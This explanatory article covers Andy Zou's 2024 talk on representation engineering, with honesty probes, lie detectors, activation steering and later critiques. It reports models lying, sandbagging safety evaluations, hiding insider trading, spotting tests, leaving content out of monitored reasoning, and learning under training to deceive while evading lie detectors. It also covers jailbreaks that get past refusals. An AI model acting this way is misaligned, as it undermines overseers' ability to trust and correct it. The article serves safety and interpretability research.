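# Andy Zou's FAR.AI Alignment Workshop talk on representation engineering

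## What was the talk, and why did Zou want to study models from the top down?

*Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (2024) is a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andy Zou about reading and changing the internal workings of language models to make them safer. Zou gave it in Santa Cruz, California, at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, an AI safety meeting that the nonprofit research organization FAR.AI ran on 24–25 October 2024. FAR.AI released the recording, which is about 19 minutes long, on YouTube that December. Its report on the event, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), gives the attendance as 160 and lists Zou under interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

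Zou was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his web page lists Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson as his advisers. He had also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that works on the security of AI models. His talk presents two papers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) set out the general approach and applied it to honesty, among other things. Zou's affiliations on that paper were Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The second paper, from June 2024, introduced circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal state once the model starts to produce harmful output.

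The talk does not come from FAR.AI's earlier workshop, held in New Orleans on 10–11 December 2023. FAR.AI's page for that event, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* (2023), lists 35 recordings, and none is by Zou. But Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counted 38 talks, so Zou may have given one there that FAR.AI never published.

### Activations, directions and circuits

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers by simple arithmetic to produce new lists. The network uses the final lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes at each layer for each token are its activations, which change with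 the text. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that govern the arithmetic, and they stay fixed after training. Researchers can see all of these numbers, as Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stressed in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond to a direction in that space. If h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and v is a list of the same length that marks a concept's direction, then the sum h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … scores how strongly the concept is present. The list v is called a reading vector. Researchers can also strengthen the concept by adding a multiple of v to h while the model runs, which is called steering. A pattern of activations that stands for something,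 such as truth or danger, is called a representation, and it usually spreads over many neurons, the single units of the network. Nanda's explanation, in the same interview, was that a model seems to squeeze millions of concepts into perhaps ten thousand numbers, so any one neuron helps represent many of them.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network from its parts. They look for circuits, small groups of neurons or other features whose connections carry out an identifiable step, and hope to combine these into an account of the whole network. This has worked in some cases. Nanda analyzed a small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and found that it had learned, without being taught it, an algorithm based on trigonometric identities. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier talk for FAR.AI, he described a check on this result. Deleting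 the components that the algorithm needs ruined the model's performance, while deleting everything else improved it slightly.

### The case for starting at the top

Zou complained that researchers had found interesting rules in small models and constrained settings, but that those rules had hardly affected how anyone monitored or controlled the models in use. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had remarked that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much, and Zou extended that remark to interpretability. A year earlier, Zou and colleagues had made the related point that identifying circuits takes a great deal of manual work.

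Zou and colleagues took their alternative from neuroscience, where a 2021 paper by David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two views of the brain. In the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from connections between individual neurons, and explaining it means describing the circuit. In the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition lies in the activity of whole populations of neurons, which researchers describe as points and paths in a space. Zou argued that the Sherringtonian approach had trouble scaling to higher cognition, that mechanistic interpretability had inherited this problem, and that neuroscientists were gradually moving to the Hopfieldian view.

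Some neuroscientists see the two views as compatible. *Spaces in the Brain*, for example, treats the single neuron and the population as complementary and equally valid, and Zou acknowledged in the talk that combining them could be interesting. The population view was also less new to machine learning than the 2023 paper implied. Zou and colleagues wrote that it had no analogue there, but their survey of earlier work lists linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a concept, and several methods for editing activations.

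The third and most general step in Zou's argument was that neural networks are complex systems, and complex systems often obey simple laws at a level far above their parts. For example, the particles in a gas move chaotically, but one short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, one can estimate how often a word occurs in a language from its rank alone. The second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. (Judging by his description, this is Zipf's law.) He said that neither rule requires examining the system's inner workings, and he wanted to find similar rules for networks. He therefore took representations as his unit of analysis, including both weights and activations. His procedure, which he compared to a brain scan, was to put the model in a situation that elicits the behavior of interest, record its activity,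 look for structure in the recording, and use that structure to monitor or change the model.

### Does the gas law carry over?

Zou said that the gas law is "protected by statistical mechanics", and the phrase is exact. Take N molecules of mass m in a volume V. Newton's laws give the pressure P that their collisions exert on the walls:

PV = ⅓ N m⟨v²⟩

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The equipartition theorem ties that average to the temperature T, with k as Boltzmann's constant:

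½ m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

Substituting the second into the first gives PV = NkT. The individual speeds drop out, and only their average matters. With about 10²³ molecules, random deviations from the average are a few parts in a trillion. Because the derivation assumes that molecules barely interact, it also shows why the law fails in a dense gas.

Neither the talk nor the 2023 paper has anything comparable for neural networks. The paper appeals to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" and to examples of structure that appeared in trained networks without anyone designing it. Its most concrete evidence against circuit-based explanations is that certain image networks keep working surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers, and that language models have similar properties. Zou and colleagues called these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.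 The findings are evidence against the view that each ability depends on one fragile chain of neurons, but a network with backup circuits would also survive the loss of a layer. The experiments also do not identify any higher-level quantities that could be used to predict what the network will do next.

One result in the same paper suggests that controlling a model from the top can also have unexpected effects. In the appendix, Zou and colleagues recommend control from the top because changes to low-level mechanisms have diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of a system. But when they steered the chat model LLaMA-2-Chat-13B toward happiness, its rate of compliance with harmful instructions rose from 0 to 100 percent. Steering it toward sadness left the rate at 0. They described the effect as surprising, though psychologists had long known that people in a good mood comply more readily.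 Nobody had an equation linking a model's "happiness" to its refusals, like the one that predicts how heating a sealed gas will change its pressure.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed a standard for justifying the analogy. Zou had taken his two views of the brain from one of them, John Krakauer. For them, emergence requires a coarser and shorter description of a system that still predicts its behavior, so that the microscopic details no longer matter. In a gas, complex behavior comes from simple, nearly identical parts, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. They call a language model a "knowledge-in" system because it absorbs structure from a huge body of text, and training adjusts every component individually. Such a system may still have higher-level properties that make the details irrelevant, but these can't be assumed, and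 Krakauer and colleagues hold that a claim of emergence must describe the local mechanisms as well as the global properties. This requires much more than Zou's phrase about not looking under the hood would suggest. They did find one case persuasive, unpublished work on an image network in which the statistics of the weights changed qualitatively at a particular model size.

Meanwhile, physicists and theorists have been working on the missing theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argued that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which uses averages and aggregate statistics to describe networks much as pressure and temperature describe gases. They want it to cover a network's representations eventually, but they call present understanding primitive, and the simple laws they cite so far concern things like how error falls as models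 grow. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, still describes an active search for a framework that captures the collective behavior of networks, and no one has derived a law about honesty or harmfulness from any of this work.

Zipf's law is a real regularity, but it can't be used to work out what a text means or whether it is true. So a simple high-level law may describe a quantity that safety researchers don't care about. The analogies give a reason to look for rules about representations, but they don't establish the rules that Zou and others have found. Those rules need to be tested on each model.

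### Prediction, control and understanding

Atticus Geiger, who works on causal methods in interpretability, spoke in the same session as Zou and applied a different standard. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) said that interpretability is for predicting what a model will do, controlling it, and understanding it. A probe helps with prediction, but a sufficiently powerful one only measures how much information about a concept the activations contain, not whether the model uses that information. For control, Geiger thought that researchers too seldom compared steering with the obvious alternatives of prompting the model for the behavior or training it on examples. He knew of no setting yet in which steering was clearly the better choice. Asked about the same alternatives after his own talk, Zou replied that prompting has small effects and that training needs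 data that people must collect and label, whereas his methods need no labels.

Geiger reserved the word "understand" for something stricter, and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher might hypothesize that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum would be 3 and the answer 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum would be 9. To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs the first problem again, but replaces the activations thought to hold the 3 with those thought to hold the 9 in the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network must answer 12, which is 9 + 3. When many such swaps give the predicted answers, the researcher has evidence that the network computes x + y and uses it as hypothesized. Geiger calls this framework causal abstraction.

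This addresses the weak point in the gas analogy by offering a way to test whether a higher-level variable is really there. It also blurs the line between the camps, because Geiger counts himself in mechanistic interpretability but starts from a high-level hypothesis and works downward. He says the mathematics was developed partly for weather and brain data, where scientists also want to combine many small variables into a few large ones but can rarely intervene. Researchers can intervene on a neural network as often as they like.

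Nanda moved further toward Zou's side. He told 80,000 Hours that the ambition to understand models fully had not worked out, and called himself "a big convert to probes". It had failed partly because models run many rough heuristics in parallel, even for a question as easy as which sport Michael Jordan played, and use concepts that nobody thought to look for. In December 2025, Nanda described a case that had impressed him in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk at another FAR.AI workshop. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then largely stopped treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could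 evaluate it again. Nanda said that ambitious reverse engineering had been no use for this.

He did not dismiss the more elaborate tools. His team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break activations down into many separate features. These performed worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, but they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations. In all of his applications, Zou starts with a known concept, such as honesty or harmfulness, and then looks for it.

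The two camps have also reported much the same finding about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Zou and colleagues found that a reading vector still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90 percent accuracy in the model Vicuna-13B, even under an attack that got past its refusals in the vast majority of cases. Nanda and his collaborators later used probes to find that jailbroken models still represent a request as harmful, and that the jailbreak only keeps this from leading to a refusal. Nanda added that attackers have had little chance to practice against such probes.

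They still disagree about what to fund. Dan Hendrycks, the 2023 paper's senior author, wants less money for mechanistic work. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp can capture a model with terabytes of weights, and that any such explanation will leave out the rare cases where the danger lies. The argument is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to a reading vector, which reduces thousands of activations to one score. Nanda opposes a large cut, and the 2023 paper's appendix recommends both top-down and bottom-up research, with "staircases" between them.

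Nanda raised another problem that better tools alone will not solve. When a model states something false, it may be lying, mistaken, or following a rule of thumb without any belief about the matter. Researchers often have no independent way to tell which.

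## Can a model's belief and its lies be read from its activations?

Zou thought activations could give researchers the independent check they lack on whether a model is lying. If they can read what a model believes from its activations, they can compare that with what it writes and treat a mismatch as a lie. His method for reading activations is Linear Artificial Tomography, a name that alludes to brain scanning.

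### How the reading works

Researchers first write prompts that make the activations differ mainly in the chosen concept. For honesty, Zou and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and followed each instruction with the same statement. Truthfulness is a property of the text rather than the speaker, so for that concept they showed the model a question with an answer and ended the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".

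The second step is to run the prompts and record the activations at a given layer. For truthfulness, they used the last token, just before the model outputs its verdict. For honesty, they used every token of the response, because a speaker has to stay honest or dishonest throughout.

In the third step they pair the recordings, subtract one from the other, and look for the direction along which the differences vary most. If d₁, d₂, … are the differences and d̄ is their average, this direction is the list v of length 1 that makes

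Σ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

as large as possible. Statisticians call it the first principal component, and here it becomes the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. A new activation h then gets the score h · v.

In a model with only two activations, three honest prompts might produce (3,1), (2,4) and (4,2), and the matching dishonest prompts (1,1), (0,4) and (2,2). The second number depends on the text but not on the instruction, so every difference is (2,0). Identical differences have no variation to analyze. Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference, which gives (2,0), (−2,0) and (2,0). These vary only along the first axis, so v = (1,0), and a new activation of (2.5,3) scores 2.5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2.5. The honest examples average 3 and the dishonest ones 1, so the new activation is closer to the honest ones. The separation is still imperfect, because the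 honest (2,4) and the dishonest (2,2) both score 2.

The direction (−1,0) fits the differences just as well but gives the new activation a score of −2.5, so the differences alone don't determine which end means "honest". The researcher can work this out for honesty by checking which instruction produced which recording. The pairs for truthfulness are random, so somebody has to know whether at least a few of the answers are true.

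Zou and his colleagues found the truthfulness direction without labels but used a few labeled examples to choose its sign and layer, which qualifies his remark that his techniques need no labeled data. They used 25 examples from a science test, or five or six question-and-answer pairs in other versions of the experiment. That is very little labeling, but the choice of layer can matter a lot. In one version, the layer they chose gave the 13B model an accuracy of 54.2 percent, while the best layer in hindsight gave 64.2 percent. They also warned that a small fraction of runs does much worse, when the first component picks up a superficial feature of the few examples.

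### Truthfulness, honesty and TruthfulQA

A truthful model avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest model states what it believes. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Ordinary accuracy tests don't distinguish this kind of mistake from a lie.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Zou and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, in which each question has one correct answer. In the standard scoring, the model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the activation reading, it is the answer with the highest truthfulness score. They also asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale, from "very low" to "very high", and averaged the ratings, weighting each rating by its probability.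 The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The ranges in the last column cover the results from three sets of examples from which they extracted the direction.

| Model | Most probable answer | Model's own ratings | Read from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

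On five ordinary question-answering tests, the readings also scored about 1 to 11 points higher on average than the answers LLaMA-2 models gave after seeing a few solved examples. So the activations contain information about correctness that the usual scoring misses.

Zou drew a stronger conclusion from the gap on TruthfulQA: "a lot of the times, the model is actually lying." The 70B model's own ratings are evidence against this. They raise accuracy from 29.9 to 59.2 percent, about three quarters of the way to the best activation reading, so most of the improvement is available in ordinary output when the question is asked in a different form. Only the 7B model fits Zou's description, since its ratings barely improve on the standard score while its activations do far better. But a small model that handles rating scales badly would produce the same pattern.

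The standard score also measures how much probability the model assigns to a text, not what it asserts. Misconceptions are common in the text that models learn from, so a good predictor should give them a high probability, just as a person can complete an old wives' tale without believing it. The model asserts nothing in this test, so it cannot be lying. This would explain why the 70B model scores no better than the 7B one. Zou and colleagues suggested instead that larger models may be less honest.

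Zou also argued for calling the internal measure a belief because it hardly changes when the prompt contains a misleading hint. In the experiment behind this claim, the user suggested a random rating for the answer before asking for the model's view. The measure's stability depended on which token it was read from. At the last token, the method's default, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 30 percent for the 7B model and 24 percent for the 13B model, while the accuracy of the models' own ratings fell by 15 and 21 percent. At a token inside the word "truthfulness", a little earlier in the prompt, the measure's accuracy fell by only about 1 percent or less.

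### Does the direction track truth?

Even if the activations hold information that the output leaves out, that information may not be a belief about what is true. A few months before the 2023 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of probe on Meta's older LLaMA 30b model. They trained the first kind on labeled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. These probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. When the facts were negated, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53 to 60 percent. The second kind of probe needs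 no labels and is trained to find probabilities that add up to 1 for a statement and its negation. It reached 50 to 57 percent, mostly by learning to detect which sentence contained the negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann thought that better training data would not remove the difficulty. People can only label statements that are clearly true or false, and among these "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Logical consistency doesn't isolate truth either. For any statement x and any property P,

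Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the same rule as a probe for truth. In a footnote they extended most of these objections, with some changes, to methods that use principal components, as Zou's does.

TruthfulQA tests one of these rival interpretations, because common belief differs from the truth on its questions. A direction that represented "commonly believed" should score badly there, and the directions that Zou and colleagues took from ordinary science questions scored 50 to 66 percent. This is some evidence against that interpretation, but not against "what a textbook would say", which agrees with the truth on nearly all of these questions.

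In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failure on negation. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions. One, g, separates true from false in general. The other, q, also separates them, but points the opposite way for negated sentences. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

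t g + t p q

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, it gives a negated sentence the score t(|g|² − |q|²). This score has the wrong sign whenever q is longer than g, so the probe can do worse than chance. Bürger and his co-authors learned g alone and built a detector that was 95 percent accurate on simple lies and 82 percent accurate on more realistic ones.

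Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failures of truth probes more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements in six subjects and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes beat chance, which is a low bar, in all six subjects with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in four with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, and in none with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is also the model whose own ratings Zou's readings had outperformed by the most, so the best case for a hidden belief comes from a model in which simple probes find no consistent direction for truth.

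Whether models have beliefs depends partly on how belief is defined. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They had motivated the use condition with an investor who gets good forecasts by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Geiger made the same point about probes. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to several models. Large models did well on accuracy, and they met the use condition because steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Training on varied data gave directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. If belief is defined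 by the role it plays, these results support Zou's claim that models have beliefs, but not his claim that TruthfulQA catches them lying.

### The lie detector

Zou's lie detector uses a different direction, taken from the prompts about an honest and a dishonest person. On new examples, this direction distinguished the two instructions with over 90 percent accuracy. Zou and colleagues built these examples from true statements, so the result shows that the model's instruction can be read from its activations, but not that a lie can be. To make a detector, they reversed the sign of the honesty score and summed it over the middle 20 layers at each token.

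In the talk, Zou showed a model's answers to two role-play prompts. In the first, the model had copied a friend's homework and was asked what it would tell the teacher. It confessed, and the detector stayed green. In the second, the model had killed a person and didn't want to get caught. It answered that it would tell the police it had been at home, and the detector responded strongly. Nobody had instructed the model to lie, so this result goes beyond the training examples, but "lying" here means contradicting the premise of a story.

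The detector also raised false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, a student with a D− has to report the grade on the honor system. The model wrote that it would admit to the D−, although it might be tempting to lie "and say that I did better", and the detector flagged those words. Zou and colleagues inferred that it also responds when a model merely considers lying, and left a full evaluation to later work. In the talk, Zou counted an invented president for the year 2030 as another lie. By his own definition, the invention is a lie only if the model believes something else, and a detector that responds to both inventions and lies can't distinguish between them.

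A related problem, raised in the Alignment Forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, is that researchers often validate such detectors on data close to what they trained on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, at the safety organization Apollo Research, ran a harder test in 2025. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct while it followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts, they then tested the probes where the model deceived spontaneously, by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes based on logistic regression did best at distinguishing deception from unrelated text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses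 with a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *AgentDecept* (2026) covers agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. A probe for falsified results had a 0.979 chance of ranking a random deceptive case above a random harmless one, but it detected 18.9 percent of deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and 56.8 percent at a rate of 2 percent. The false-alarm rates are per turn, so at 2 percent an agent would trigger one false alarm on average over fifty harmless turns. The probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from another, Gemini. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can recognize deception in a transcript, not whether the deceiving model's own activations reveal it.

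Role-play is still a problem too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Bürger, whose detector did so well in 2024, co-wrote the paper, which now calls such probes "far from reliable". In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Probes for false statements don't target this kind of deception.

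Nobody knows for certain what a model believes, so Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and checked their written reasoning to verify it. When a prompt told models to lie, detection worked better on more capable models across the 31 tested. When the lying came from training, the performance of every detector based on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply. Only another model that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

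However, written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These trends make a working method of reading activations more useful.

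### Training against the detector

An audience member asked after the talk whether a measurement of truth would be robust enough to train against, or to withstand a self-aware model that tried to fool it. Zou replied that a measurement stops being a good one when it becomes the target, so benchmarks should stay separate from methods. He added that his readings generalize well from perhaps 128 examples in a narrow format to very different settings. This generalization doesn't answer the question, because training against a detector creates a pressure that a change of setting doesn't. Training favors anything that lowers the penalty for detected lies, and a model can lower it either by lying less or by lying in ways the detector misses.

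Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI studied which of these happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They trained a model on responses labeled for preference with the help of a lie detector. When the model generated its own responses during training, it could end up deceiving in over 85 percent of cases while evading the detector. The same kind of training produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. When the model learned from a fixed set of responses instead, deception stayed below 25 percent with realistic detectors. These results support Zou's warning, but they also show that training against a detector does not always ruin the detector.

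Training a model to evade a detector can defeat it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) did this to its own method of reading a model's hidden knowledge, and it advises auditors to combine such readings with other checks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which detectors that score each token separately, as Zou's does, were highly vulnerable to such training, while probes that take the maximum over a text or use attention to weigh its tokens resisted it.

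Probes can also fail when nobody has trained against them. The same 2026 paper cites an experiment in which four models were trained by reinforcement learning with no penalty from any probe. Truth probes then did worse than chance on subjects outside their training data, with an average score of 0.376, where guessing gives 0.5. One possible cause is how researchers fit the probes. While a model answers truthfully, a probe can learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because the two match. If it has learned to detect the coming answer, it gets everything backwards once the model starts to answer falsely. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts separated true from false perfectly, even in a model trained with rewards to answer falsely every time, so the activations still contained information about truth that the first probes had missed.

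## Can changing the activations make a model more honest?

After the lie detector, which leaves the model unchanged, Zou changed the activations to bring what the model writes closer to what it seems to believe. This also tests whether the reading vector influences the output.

### How to change an activation

Zou and colleagues used three operations. Take an activation h = (1,4) and a vector v = (2,0) that marks a concept. Addition gives h + v = (3,4), which strengthens the concept, and subtraction gives (−1,4), which weakens it. Projection removes the concept from the activation:

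h − (h · v / |v|²) v

Here h · v is 2 and |v|² is 4, so the formula subtracts half of v and leaves (0,4). The piecewise operation adds v when h · v is positive and subtracts it when h · v is negative. It turns (1,4) into (3,4) and (−1,4) into (−3,4), so it strengthens whichever tendency is already there.

The simplest choice of vector is the reading vector, which pushes every input in the same direction. A contrast vector is specific to the input. To compute it, researchers run the same text with two opposed prompts, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Because a change at one layer alters all the later ones, they work upward from the earliest layer and recompute the contrast after each change. They do this while the model is in use, and it takes more than three times the usual computation.

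Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves that work into training. Researchers freeze the original model and add small trainable matrices to some of its attention weights, which govern how the model combines information from different tokens. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the size in the 7B model, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training then brings the adapted model's activations as close as possible to the target

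r + α v(contrast) + β v(reading)

where r is the original model's activation for the same text. If r is (1,4), the contrast vector is (0.2,0), α is 5 and β is 0, the target is (2,4). For honesty, Zou and colleagues did set α to 5 and β to 0, so the reading vector played no part. The finished matrices can be merged into the model, which then costs no more to run than before.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA under the standard scoring.

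| Model | Unchanged | Reading vector | LoRRA | Contrast vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 31.0 | 34.1 | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 35.9 | 42.4 | 47.5 | 54.0 |

The contrast vector raised the 13B model's accuracy to the level that Zou and colleagues had read from its activations, and closed 60 to 70 percent of the gap for the 7B model. The fixed reading vector helped much less, especially with the 7B model.

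These results show that the directions affect the output. They are weaker evidence about honesty, because the prompts asked for truthful answers and the benchmark measures whether answers are true, not whether the model believes them. LoRRA training also improved the 13B model's accuracy on ordinary science questions, where a model has little reason to lie. A smaller demonstration tests honesty more directly. A model told to lie denied that the world's highest mountain was in the Himalayas, and adding the honesty vector made it name Mount Everest. Subtracting the vector made a model give a false answer to a question it had answered correctly, so it evidently knew the right answer.

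### Honesty or caution?

In the talk, Zou returned to the model that had killed a person and claimed to have been at home. With its honesty increased, it told the police that it wasn't going to say anything. Zou said, "So technically, that's not lying." The model that had invented a president for 2030 now answered that the president was unknown.

The answer about 2030 is honest because it correctly reports what the model can know. The answer to the police is harder to classify, because silence avoids a falsehood but doesn't tell the police what happened. A vector that only made the model more reserved could have produced both answers. Distinguishing honesty from reserve would require questions that an honest speaker must answer with an admission, and ordinary questions that a merely cautious model would start to decline.

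Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, ran a test of the first kind. The model had supposedly made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user asked about it, and the model had a hidden instruction to deflect. The scoring counted omissions as dishonesty. Steering still raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B, to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 depending on the method. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a blog post on the same experiments, shows the steered model confessing to things it otherwise denied.

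So an honesty vector can produce admissions as well as silence. But Herbster and colleagues extracted their vector from 50 scenarios in which the honest response was an admission. Zou's came from instructions to tell the truth or to pretend to be an honest person, which don't specify whether a speaker should volunteer the facts.

### Is it better than asking?

Zou's remark that prompting has little effect came from results on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Zou and colleagues had found that directly asking a model to be more truthful did not raise the standard score.

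That result did not hold up on a benchmark designed to measure lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to lie about a verifiable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. It also asked about the fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent neutral answers counted as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicted them counted as a lie. This method separates honesty from accuracy, and because it relies only on behavior, it avoids the dispute over what activations reveal about belief.

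Ren and colleagues listed ten models, whose rate of lying in the 1,500 examples ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Zou and colleagues suspected that larger models may be less honest, and these results support that better than their own TruthfulQA scores do.

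Ren and colleagues then tried to reduce lying in two Llama 2 models. A short instruction to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful" improved the honesty score by 12.2 percent for the 7B model and 8.8 percent for the 13B model. LoRRA improved it by 6.6 and 13.1 percent, respectively. Neither method came close to eliminating lies. Zou advised on the LoRRA runs, so poor implementation is unlikely to explain LoRRA's limited effect. The higher scores could also reflect more evasive answers, because evasions don't count as lies and a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

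Geiger, who had called for more such comparisons at the Santa Cruz workshop, was a co-author of a large one three months later. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. They tested 500 concepts at each of four places in the models, with 144 training examples per concept. Another model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings,

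3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which falls to 0 if any one of them is 0. A model that talked fluently about bridges and ignored the instruction would therefore gain nothing.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and fine-tuning with small added matrices scored 0.615. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues devised themselves, scored 0.543. Steering with the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples scored 0.239, and Zou's Linear Artificial Tomography scored 0.127. Prompting also improved from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the steering methods gained little or nothing. Zou's experience with prompts on Llama 2 may therefore be a poor guide to larger models that follow instructions better.

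AxBench doesn't test honesty directly, though. Many of its concepts concern particular words, and Wu and colleagues paired the activations for Zou's method at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched honest with dishonest prompts. Wu and colleagues also left out contrast vectors and LoRRA, the methods that had worked best on TruthfulQA. Some of the gap may also come from poorly chosen vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) revisited the sparse autoencoders that had done badly in AxBench. When labeled data was used to select and name the features, steering came close to the fine-tuning score, which was still well below the score for prompting.

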